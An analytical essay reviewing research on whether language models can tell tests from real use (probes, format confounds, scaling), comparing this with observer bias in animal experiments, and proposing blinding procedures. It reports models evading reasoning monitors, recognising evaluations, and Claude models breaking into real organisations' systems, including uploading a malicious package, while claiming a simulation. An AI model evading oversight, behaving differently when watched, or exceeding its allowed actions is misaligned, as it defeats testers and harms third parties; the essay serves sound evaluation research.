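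In EvalDetectBench, a model reads a finished transcript and then answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the output is more likely to go to a user or to a grader. The model's rating of the transcript is the share of its answers that point to a test. Li and colleagues chose the most revealing questions for each model from a list of 20, because asking every model the same questions can understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08. Twelve models rated 746 transcripts, with AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

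Asking a model "was this a test?" may itself lead it to rate a test as more likely. If the question raises every rating by the same amount, the order of the ratings stays the same and so does the AUROC, which is why Li and colleagues prefer it to the raw ratings. But the question can still distort the AUROC if it raises ratings more for some kinds of transcript than for others.

They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That seems roughly right, but only if the model answers honestly, which they concede nobody has tested. A model doing a task can also investigate its surroundings, for example by trying to reach the internet, so it might learn more than a reader of the transcript could.

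Li and colleagues also found a confound in the transcripts of real use. They had six models produce transcripts from real coding sessions, then had each model rate all of them. Although all the transcripts represented real use, 11.25% of the variation in the ratings was explained by which model had written them. Every rater judged Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. If a tester compared tests taken by one company's model with real conversations from another's, the rater could therefore tell them apart by recognising the writer. Replacing as many as nine of the final messages with the rater's own did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking real conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

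### Crossing format with context

Instead of questioning a model, researchers with access to its activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from those activations. If a probe can distinguish tests from real use, the activations must differ between the two in some way, but almost any difference would be enough for the probe to succeed.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated two of these differences. One is context, meaning whether a prompt comes from a test or from someone who wants help. The other is format, meaning whether it has the fixed structure of a benchmark question or is free-form. Researchers usually train a probe to tell benchmark questions from chat messages, so context and format always change together. Devbunova trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, using 1,076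 questions from three standard benchmarks and as many opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The questions and messages were closely matched in length.

Devbunova then added the two missing combinations, real requests in benchmark format and free-form tests. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, created the first group by rewriting ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The second group used the first line of each exercise in MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models reason about dialogue. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer revealed whether a prompt was a test or a real request. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as "evaluation".

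| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of dialogue exercises | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | Real use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages, rewritten | Real use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Averaging over the cells shows how much each factor moves the standard probe's verdict:

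format: (98.8 + 94.5)/2 − (0.0 + 0.0)/2 ≈ 97 points

context: (98.8 + 0.0)/2 − (94.5 + 0.0)/2 ≈ 2 points.

The same sums for the second probe give about 3 points for format and 96 for context.

Devbunova also had users' messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure. The standard probe still classified almost none of them as tests, so it was responding to the layout rather than the tone. At first, some of the multiple-choice rewrites contained an answer that DeepSeek had filled in. The probe classified only 55–70% of these rewrites as tests, compared with 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers. This artifact hid part of the effect, whereas the artifacts that worried Jensen would have created it.

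The standard probe is clearly not a good detector of context, but it is less clear that the model was wrong about the rewritten messages. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a contract and another model turns the request into a question with options A to D, the result differs from a test question only in its origin. A person who saw only the final text would probably call it a test too.

### What the second probe may have learned

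Devbunova concludes that the second probe "successfully learns the underlying concept". This is doubtful, because its test prompts were a random fifth of the same pools that supplied its training prompts. In those pools, every ShareGPT message counted as real use and every question from MuTual and the three benchmarks counted as a test. A probe that had learned to recognise these datasets would score just as well as one that had learned to recognise testing.

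The rewriting makes this easier, because DeepSeek rewrote users' messages but not the benchmark questions. Within the benchmark format, any trace of DeepSeek's style is therefore a sign of real use. The result for the dialogue exercises is even more suspicious. Devbunova kept only the first line of each, and many of these lines could probably have come from an ordinary conversation. Yet the second probe classified every one as a test. It is hard to see what it could have detected in them except the style of MuTual.

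Two further results point the same way. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from safety benchmarks, which contain harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses. Both probes classed all 920 as real use, although every one comes from a test. A general detector of tests should have caught some of them. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, since many harmful requests could pass for a real user's and the model may have taken them that way.)

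The other result comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, in which Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to classify prompts from Devbunova's four groups. The same Llama model had an AUROC of 0.491, no better than guessing. Either the model represents the context almost perfectly but can't use that representation to answer a question, or the probe found something else. Given how the groups were made, the second seems more likely to me to explain most of the difference, but the experiment doesn't rule out the first.

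Leaving whole datasets out of the training would help settle this. The experimenter could train the probe on two benchmarks and ShareGPT, then test it on a third benchmark and another collection of conversations, each in both formats. The experimenter should have DeepSeek rewrite the benchmark questions as well as the users' messages. The probe should still do well on the new datasets if it has learned to recognise tests, but little better than chance if it has learned to recognise its sources. People should also try to sort the prompts into tests and real use. If they can't, there may be no context in the text for a model to represent.

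### Does the signal survive rewriting?

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 downloadable models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Devbunova gives the human figure as 0.92, so the lower one may apply only to the chat transcripts. Training in following instructions helped more than size did. It raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a family of models, while ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.07.

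On Devbunova's prompts, most of this ability disappeared. The best model's AUROC was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508. Gemma and the Llama model classified nearly all benchmark-style prompts the same way, whether they came from tests or users. Many of the models that seemed to recognise tests had therefore relied on the format.

But Nayan and colleagues also report that the internal signal persists when rewriting the questions makes the models' answers less accurate. They rewrote the SAD questions in several ways while keeping the meaning. Even a neutral paraphrase made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. Under rewriting, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the original questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions of questions held out of its training.

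Nayan and colleagues take this as evidence of a real representation that does not depend on format. The result shows that the probe wasn't relying on exact wording. But the questions used to train and evaluate the probe all came from SAD, and a paraphrase keeps the subject matter, so the probe could have learned which subjects tend to appear in SAD's tests. Probes that the same researchers built from other prompts reached at most 0.86 on SAD. Differences in method might explain some of the gap, but training on SAD probably explains some of it too.

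That 0.86 is arguably the more interesting number, because the probe had not been trained on that dataset and so could not simply recognise it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built an even cleaner probe for six models with 7 to 49 billion weights, using just 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer (a layer is one of the successive steps in which a model processes text), the probe separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. Random directions in the activations did not separate them in this way.

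So a moderate signal does seem to carry over from one dataset to another. It may still be a signal of format, because Heidari's benchmark questions and conversations differed in format as well as in context. None of these papers tested a probe like Heidari's on prompts that vary format and context independently, which would be a fairly easy experiment.

### Model size and the kind of cue

Small models may depend on format while larger ones work out what a prompt is for. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to about 14 billion weights to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Another model sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion weights, format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models, they made up about 60%, and another 35% or so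 were that the model recognised a particular benchmark or inferred that someone was testing a skill.

The reasons the models gave may not be the ones that determined their verdicts. A small model might mention the layout just because it is easy to describe. Singh and Chaudhary therefore estimated how much each piece of the prompt contributed to the verdict. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of pieces carried about 70% of the signal, compared with 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This fits the researchers' account, but the comparison covers only two models, and a model could also rely on many small signs of format.

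They also edited 200 prompts to remove signs of a test. This changed the verdict to real use in 59.5% of cases for Phi-3 Mini and 48% for Phi-3 Medium. For the Gemma 3 models, from smallest to largest, the figures were 46.5%, 56% and 40.5%. If small models relied on format and larger ones mostly didn't, I would expect the figures to fall further and more steadily as model size increased. These results don't establish a shift towards context, though it is plausible. All six models are also tiny by current standards.

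Studies disagree on whether larger models are better at telling tests from real use. Chaudhary and colleagues argued in 2025 that the internal signal grows predictably with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no such pattern. In Qwen 2.5, the probe's AUROC on SAD fluctuated between 0.69 and 0.79 across six sizes. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 with 2 billion weights to 0.660 with 9 billion and 0.586 with 27 billion. Manek chose the best layer using the same questions that produced the score, which would push even a useless probe somewhat above 0.5. There may therefore be very little signal in the largest Gemma.

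The strongest signal, 0.873, was in a Llama model with only 1 billion weights. When Manek asked that model to classify the questions, its usable answers were right 50.8% of the time. Nayan and colleagues found a similar probe score for a Llama model of that size, so the result is probably not a fluke. The probe is probably picking up a difference in topic or wording that larger models represent less prominently, since this model seems unlikely to understand testing better than one 30 times larger.

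Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were good at classifying transcripts were no better on Devbunova's prompts and did not have stronger internal signals. Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three loosely related things. That may well be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. With about 35 models, a correlation smaller than about 0.33 would not be statistically significant, and many of the models scored so close to chance on Devbunova's prompts that their scores had little real variation to correlate with other measures.

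### Saying it and acting on it

A model can carry the signal without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each of their six models to an honesty benchmark and had another model look for signs that the writer suspected a test. Between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers contained none. The probe's reading of a prompt also said almost nothing about whether the model would voice a suspicion, since the correlation never exceeded 0.19. All of these prompts were from a test, though, and nearly all the answers got the same score, so a high correlation was never likely. (Steering the activations along the probe's direction did make some models mention testing more often, which is evidence about mechanism.)

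Evidence that models act on a suspicion of being tested is harder to get. The obvious experiment is to keep the task the same and tell the model whether it is real. Nayan and colleagues did this with 200 harmful requests and 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, but with only 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response. A tester who ran only these two conditions might conclude that models behave better when they know about a test.

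But compliance dropped even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. The drop can't be a reaction to testing if the opposite message has the same effect. An academic framing left compliance at 18.1%, so extra words alone don't explain the drop. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes a model more careful, which looks a lot like sensitization. The effect of the model thinking it is in a test is the difference between the grader and real-situation conditions, which is only one percentage point.

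In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. It complied at almost the same rate, 11.2% for real requests and 11.4% for hypothetical ones, because most of the drop in refusals became ambiguous answers. A hypothetical request also isn't necessarily a test, since people often ask chatbots hypothetical questions, and a model might reasonably answer them more freely.

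Nayan and colleagues found that the models best at spotting tests were the least sensitive to test framing, even after allowing for size. This was the study's only strong correlation (−0.79), and it counts against the simplest version of the worry, that models misbehave less in tests because they recognise them. If that were so, the models best at spotting tests should be the most sensitive to such framing. The pattern may not hold for much more capable models, which could notice subtler cues and have better reasons to act on them.

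### How often leading models suspect a test

The most capable models voice suspicion much more often than Heidari's did. Li and colleagues recount that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs in 2025, and that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy or discovering unethical information, where testers most need natural behaviour.

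The latest figure, from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is much higher. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. The trend also appears at OpenAI. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

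These percentages come from different tests and different ways of counting, so they don't form a single rising curve. More importantly, they are all rates of suspicion in tests. What a tester needs is the equivalent of Rescorla's contingency:

P(suspects a test given a test) − P(suspects a test given real use).

The 96% is only the rate at which Mythos 5.2 suspects it might be in a test when it is in one. Measuring how well it tells tests from real use requires subtracting the rate at which it has the same suspicion in comparable real tasks. If that second rate is 0%, the difference is 96 points and the model is an excellent detector. If it is 90%, the difference is 6 points and the model is mostly just suspicious. Considering that something might be a test is also much weaker than concluding that it is one.

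Models often seem to mistake real use for a test, at least when asked. Li and colleagues had six models rate one another's transcripts of real use, and about half of the verdicts were "evaluation". On some benchmarks, three leading models gave that verdict more than 83% of the time. The gap between the two rates is roughly 30 points, far smaller than one would expect from the 83% alone. It is only a rough guide because the questions were not the same.

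A model that often suspects it is being tested is a problem for testers even if it is bad at telling tests from real use. If it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, and suspects one in nearly every test, nearly all the results show how it behaves when it is suspicious. Its behaviour in real use depends on how often it is suspicious there, which developers would have to measure on real traffic.

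### Real systems taken for a simulation

A model that suspects tests too readily may treat real events as part of one. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercises wrongly, so they did have access.

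In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

This appears to be the reverse of the usual error, since the model mistook real use for a test. After publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, Anthropic held that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models said about their beliefs. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

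One piece of evidence for this is that fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to see signs of a real system when they read the same outputs one at a time. This is like using a second observer with no stake in the result. But the fresh copies didn't see the earlier context, so they apparently lacked the statement that there was no internet access, which should affect even an unbiased reader's conclusion. If one exercise in 10,000 is connected to the real internet by mistake, and a model sees evidence 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the probability that the systems are real is still only about 1%. A better control would give the fresh copies the same instructions and the full sequence of outputs, but no task to finish.

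Anthropic's other experiment is more convincing. Researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but kept attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had been attacking because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made the attacks rarer. The model had also written in several places that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real. So its stated belief probably explains less of its behaviour than it first seemed to.

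An internal research model is a better example of the reverse error. It spent a good deal of time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped at once. Even here the belief may not have been decisive, because when the researchers reran the episode, the model usually continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't make the error at all. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to proceed. (The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has not yet examined as closely.)

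It is difficult to test whether newer models would do the same. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, or they might have wrongly called it a simulation and carried on. To find out safely, testers would need a simulation that the models took for real, which gets harder to build as models get better at recognising tests.

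## Keeping the experimenter's expectations out of the result

In the tone experiment, someone had to judge by eye whether each *Paramecium* had jerked. In tests of evaluation awareness, a person or another model judges whether an answer shows suspicion. Judges who expect a certain result are more likely to find it. They may give the subject a cue, read ambiguous behaviour in the expected way, or try several analyses and report the one that gives the expected result. Hiding the group labels from the scorer makes biased scoring harder, but it doesn't undo cues the subject has already received or prevent anyone from choosing an analysis afterwards for its result.

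### Cueing the subject

In 1904 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst investigated Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. According to *People studying people* (Rosnow and Rosenthal, 1997), Pfungst found that Hans did worse when he wore blinders, when the questioner stood further away, and when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tended to lean forward when the tapping began and straighten up as it reached the right number. Hans was responding to these movements, and the questioners did not know they were helping him.

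Beran (2012), in *Did you ever hear the one about the horse that could count?*, argues that whoever knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He also cites an experiment in which handlers of drug- and explosive-sniffing dogs reported more alerts in places they wrongly believed contained the scent. Beran concludes that the handlers' beliefs changed what the dogs did. That may be right, but the handlers also reported the alerts, so they may have been quicker to count the same behaviour as an alert. A second observer who didn't know what the handlers believed could have checked whether the dogs actually behaved differently.

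An experimenter's expectations could affect the result even though a *Paramecium* cannot see the experimenter's face. The experimenter might, for example, handle trained cells more gently or leave a wire in their dish a little longer. Hennessey and colleagues largely prevented this by having timers deliver the tones and shocks. The relays clicked at each stage of a trial, so the experimenters kept them on a floor rack, where the clicks would not shake the table.

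People who question a language model by hand can easily repeat the mistake of Hans's questioners. Suppose a tester asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and moves on after every right one. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always changed its answer when challenged would score 100%, even if its first answers were random. The tester could ask "Are you sure?" every time, or leave the questioning to a script without access to the correct answers. A written prompt can also contain a cue. For example, a model asked to look out for anything artificial will express more suspicion that it is being tested than it would have unprompted.

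### Scoring what is hard to see

The clearest measurement of biased scoring in this field comes from a study of flatworms, animals with a simple brain. Like scorers in single-cell studies, the observers had to decide whether a small movement counted as a response. Cordaro and Ison (1963), in *Psychology of the Scientist*, had undergraduate volunteers watch flatworms undergoing conditioning. They led five observers to expect many responses and five others to expect few. A third group watched one worm under each expectation. The table shows how often the observers reported each movement.

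| Observers | Expected | Contractions | Head turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five | Many responses | 18% | 49% |
| Second five | Few responses | 9% | 9.9% |
| Third group | Many responses | 15.4% | 30% |
| Third group | Few responses | 4.8% | 15.4% |

Both comparisons were significant at the 0.001 level. The third group is the better evidence because the same observers reported about twice as many head turns when they expected many. Differences between strict and lenient observers cannot explain that result.

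The effect is also large compared with those that flatworm researchers were arguing about. In one disputed study, which McConnell reviews in *Comparative Physiology*, the response rate rose about 42 percentage points, from 18.4% to 60%, over 325 training trials. Expectation alone made a 39-point difference in the head turns that Cordaro and Ison's first two groups reported.

Cordaro and Ison warned against generalising from naive volunteers to experienced investigators. They still recommended making the scoring less ambiguous, perhaps by taking photographs, which would also let several people score the same movements. There is a little evidence that experienced researchers make such errors too. *People studying people* describes a count, by one of its authors, of the recording errors in a handful of experiments. The errors favoured the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would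 predict. The experiments were not a random sample, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is.

Rosenthal (1963), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, mentions another flatworm study, by Rosenthal and Halas, in which different experimenters got significantly different data from comparable worms. That study did not vary what the experimenters expected, so the differences may have come from handling or from stricter scoring. The same article describes two experiments in which students trained rats after hearing that the animals had been bred to be bright or dull. The supposedly bright rats learned better. In one of the experiments, Rosenthal later told the students that the labels were false. Those with "dull" rats found it interesting that he had fooled the others but insisted that their own rats really were dull.

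Flatworms may still be able to learn, since observer bias can be large in general without explaining a particular result. In an experiment McConnell describes, Griffard and Peirce paired light with a shock that forced the worm to turn one way, and vibration with a shock that forced it to turn the other way. They reversed the directions for half of the worms. In tests without the shock, turns in the trained direction rose from 17% to 50%, while turns in the wrong direction fell slightly, from 22% to 19%. Griffard and Peirce then repeated the study with an independent observer who did not know which direction was correct for any worm, and the results were nearly identical.

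There is no comparable check for the main *Paramecium* experiments. Hennessey and colleagues had the responses rescored from videotape without significant disagreement, but they don't say that the second scorer was blind to which group each cell belonged to. Two scorers who know the groups may agree because they share an expectation. In the 24-hour memory test, the slides carried code numbers, which would have made blinding easy, but the paper doesn't say whether the observer knew what the codes meant. Gershman and colleagues don't mention blind counting in their account of Gelber's work either.

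Hennessey's learning scores measured how much a cell's responding increased, so a bias that stayed the same throughout training would not have raised them. But an observer who expects learning expects few responses at first and many later. Suppose a cell gives the same faint twitch at all ten tones. If the observer ignores the first five twitches and counts the last five, the cell gets the highest possible score, although its response has not changed.

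Hennessey's group found the responses harder to make out at 400 and 500 hertz than at 300, and learning scores were also higher at those two frequencies. Observer bias would produce this pattern, though the cells may have learned better at the higher frequencies. The group chose 350 hertz for most later experiments as a compromise between clear responses and reliable learning.

Blind rescoring of the uncorrelated-control experiment would have been cheap. The tapes of the training give the groups away, because a trained cell reacts to a shock near the end of every tone. But both groups then received ten tones without any shocks, and a scorer who saw only that part would have had nothing but the cell's behaviour to go on. If the trained cells had still responded more, observer bias could not have explained the result. (Newer *Stentor* experiments reduce the problem with automated tapping and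 video.)

### What people already believed about cells

Expectations also affected how people interpreted results that nobody disputed. Gelber had defended her experiments by comparing *Paramecium* to a hungry dog. Jensen thought a better comparison was an earthworm that "crawls and eats its way through the earth, blundering onto food-rich soil". Winthrop Kellogg, commenting on the exchange, pointed out that there was ample evidence that worms can learn. Jensen's comparison, if accurate, would therefore have helped Gelber's case.

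Jensen's definition of learning also favoured his side. According to McConnell, it excluded even most kinds of classical conditioning. If McConnell was right, Gelber could have ruled out every artifact on Jensen's list and still not have shown learning as Jensen defined it.

Gershman and colleagues say it is hard not to feel that people on both sides had made up their minds in advance, and that "their interpretations were strongly influenced by these prejudgements". This seems right, including about sympathisers such as McConnell. He criticised the stirring experiment for lacking a control, but was easier on a later experiment by Gelber that had only three trained and three untrained cultures. She had fed one culture of each kind enough to make every cell divide, and ten hours later all the trained cultures still had more cells on a clean wire than the untrained ones. This is some evidence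 against the idea that a meal is enough to make cells cling, but it rests on a single fed culture of each kind. McConnell thought the new data seemed to invalidate Jensen's criticisms, though he wanted to see the work replicated.

He also thought it odd that Bennett and Calvin called their attempt to condition flatworms "unsuccessful", because the rise they had recorded, from 18.4% to 60%, was highly significant. But sensitization could also have produced that rise, so their conclusion may have been reasonable.

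Prior belief can reasonably affect a conclusion. Suppose one biologist thinks there is a 1% chance that *Paramecium* can form associations, and another thinks the chance is 50%. An experiment then gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the cells can form associations as if they can't. The first biologist should now put the chance at about 17% and the second at about 95%, so they can reasonably still disagree. But if the first biologist also scored every doubtful twitch as no response, the same scepticism would count twice, once in the data and once in the conclusion.

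### The argument from simplicity

Many sceptics rely, often without saying so, on a rule that the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. For Gelber's cells, this means we should not attribute their behaviour to learning if a simpler process could explain it.

1. A simple process, such as attraction to leftover bacteria, could have made the cells cling to the wire.
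2. Associative learning could also have done so, but it is a higher process.
3. If a lower process could explain a behaviour, we should not credit the organism with a higher one without independent evidence (Morgan's canon).
4. There is no independent evidence that *Paramecium* can learn associations.
5. Therefore we should not credit *Paramecium* with associative learning because of this experiment.

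The conclusion follows from the premises, but it does not imply that *Paramecium* cannot learn or that nobody needs to check.

The objection to using the canon this way is that it can let critics dismiss a result without a test. The first premise is only that a simple process *could* have produced the result, and an inventive critic can nearly always think of one. If critics dismiss each new experiment this way, none will count as independent evidence, so the fourth premise will remain true whatever the cells do.

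Morgan's canon is still a good guide to what to test first. Morgan later added that it does not rule out a higher process when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. But a simple explanation has to predict something that could turn out to be false. Jensen deserves some credit for sampling the fluid and looking for bacteria, and more than the people who cited him for decades afterwards without further tests.

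It is also unclear which explanation is simpler. Sceptics have to explain the wire results by leftover food or the effects of feeding, the tube results by a change in the response to gravity, and the light results by adaptation. A single ability to learn could explain all three, but I don't think counting explanations settles anything, because the experiments used different apparatus and we should expect them to produce different artifacts.

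People make a similar argument when they say that a language model is only repeating patterns from its training. They may well be right in a given case, but they should also say what score they would expect from repetition alone on, for instance, a test of a rule the tester has just invented.

### Graders and prompts in model evaluation

The table shows how the same problems arise when people test models.

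| Problem | With animals or cells | With language models | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | The questioner straightens up when the horse should stop | The tester challenges only wrong answers | Use a script that does not have the answers |
| Biased scoring | The observer counts a faint twitch from a trained cell | The grader knows which prompt or model produced the answer | Hide the prompt and the model's name |
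| Selective reporting | The experimenter keeps only the trained cells that improved | The tester reports the best of ten prompts | Choose the prompts first and report all of them |

Many tests have a single correct answer that a computer can check, which leaves little room for biased scoring. Bias is a bigger problem when grading essays and research reports or judging a model's reasoning, and testers increasingly use other models to do this.

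The research group Epoch AI has some evidence on how well that works. It tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch judges the results by the standards it expects of human work, which takes more effort than most benchmarks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the November round, graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the models had graded these tasks, their scores would probably have been too high. The evidence for this preference depends on people's judgement of which work was better, so it is most convincing if those people did not know who had produced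 what.

Such a preference could be favouritism or just a difference in taste. Suppose a model prefers its own report to a person's in 70% of pairs, while blind human graders prefer the model's report in 40%. The model might like long reports, whoever writes them. The tester could check this by having the model compare the person's reports with a second model's reports, which the human graders also prefer in 40% of pairs. If the first model chooses the second model's reports in 65% of pairs, then 25 of the 30 points separating it from the human graders reflect a general difference in taste, and 5 reflect a preference for its own work. Removing the writer's name might not remove those 5 points, because a model may recognise its own style. It is safer to use a grader from another company and to check its choices against people's.

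The choice of prompt can matter even more than the choice of grader. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces or a different order of examples, changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Typical differences were smaller, and newer models may be steadier. In another study that Lin describes, GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences when the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", but changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of those preferences. A researcher who tried only one set of labels could have concluded that the models' preferences were human-like or that they weren't, depending on the set.

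Choosing the best prompt inflates a score even when the prompts are all equally good. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its score will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the tester tries ten prompts and the scores vary independently, the best one will average about 58%. A tester who does this for a new model, but uses a single prompt for an old one, will find an improvement of 8 points that doesn't exist. (In practice the scores will be correlated, because the questions are the same, so the inflation will be somewhat smaller.)

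When the question is whether a model can do something dangerous at all, a tester should look for the prompt that best brings out the ability. The tester should still report that prompt's score on questions that weren't used to choose it.

### A procedure and an example

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists "reporting only best-case performance" as a common failure of such research. Much of Lin's advice fits into a short procedure for any test that compares two conditions.

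1. Develop the prompts and the scoring rule on one set of questions and keep another set for the real test.
2. Before running that test, write down the final prompts, the scoring rule, the main comparison and the number of runs. Post the plan somewhere public with a date, which researchers call preregistration.
3. Remove the condition and the model's name from the answers and shuffle them before anyone grades them.
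4. Have two graders score a random sample separately, and compare their scores.
5. Report every prompt, metric and run, including those you gave up on, along with the exact version of the model.

Adjusting a test after looking at the first few results is risky because what an experimenter sees early can influence later results. Rosenthal describes an experiment in which twelve experimenters each tested six people. For some experimenters, the first two people were accomplices who gave the expected results, and for others the accomplices gave unexpected ones. The experimenters who saw the expected results early got more of them from the remaining people, who knew nothing about the arrangement. A fixed number of runs and an automated script leave less room for early results to influence later ones.

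To illustrate the fourth step, suppose two graders read 100 answers and decide whether each contains a stated suspicion of a test. Half the answers come from prompts with a cue, such as a company called Example Corp, and half from prompts without one.

| Answers | Both say yes | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | Both say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with the cue | 14 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| 50 without the cue | 6 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
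| All 100 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 65 |

The graders agree on 85 answers, but they would agree on many of them by chance. A says yes to 30% and B to 25%, so if they were answering independently, they would agree on

0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60

of the answers. A common measure called Cohen's kappa compares their agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.63.

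The graders disagree badly about the effect of the cue, even though many researchers would call their overall agreement substantial. A finds suspicion in 46% of the answers with the cue and 14% of those without it, a difference of 32 points. B finds it in 32% and 18%, a difference of 14 points. If A knew which prompts contained the cue and B didn't, more than half of A's effect may come from that knowledge. The tester should therefore calculate the main result separately for each grader, as well as their overall agreement. If both graders had known, they might have agreed on 32 points, and the bias would not have shown up in kappa.

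Hiding the labels may not be enough, because an answer can reveal its prompt by mentioning Example Corp. The tester can ask the graders to guess which condition each answer came from. If they are right much more than half the time, they were not blind. Having them score only the passages that don't reveal the prompt then helps, just as a scorer of Hennessey's tapes could have watched only the segments with a tone and no shock.

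A more direct check is to give the graders a batch of answers with false condition labels, assigned at random. If the answers labelled as coming from the cue get more yeses, the labels are influencing the scores. Rosnow and Rosenthal recount a similar check from physics. In the early 1900s, René Blondlot set out to demonstrate that an aluminium prism bent what he called N rays, which turned out not to exist. While his assistant read out the measurements in the dark, a visiting physicist, R. W. Wood, took the prism away, and the assistant kept reading out measurements.

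## Judging a negative result

Blondlot's assistant reported an effect that did not exist. Experimenters can also miss a real effect, and blinding does little to prevent that. When a cell fails to learn or a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the test may have been unable to reveal it.

How much a failure counts depends on the test's power, which is the chance that it would have found the ability if the ability was there:

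odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose a biologist thinks it 50% likely that a cell can learn, and runs an experiment with a false-positive rate of 5%. If the experiment has a power of 95%, a negative result should lower the biologist's estimate to 5%. If the power is 20%, the estimate should fall only to 46%.

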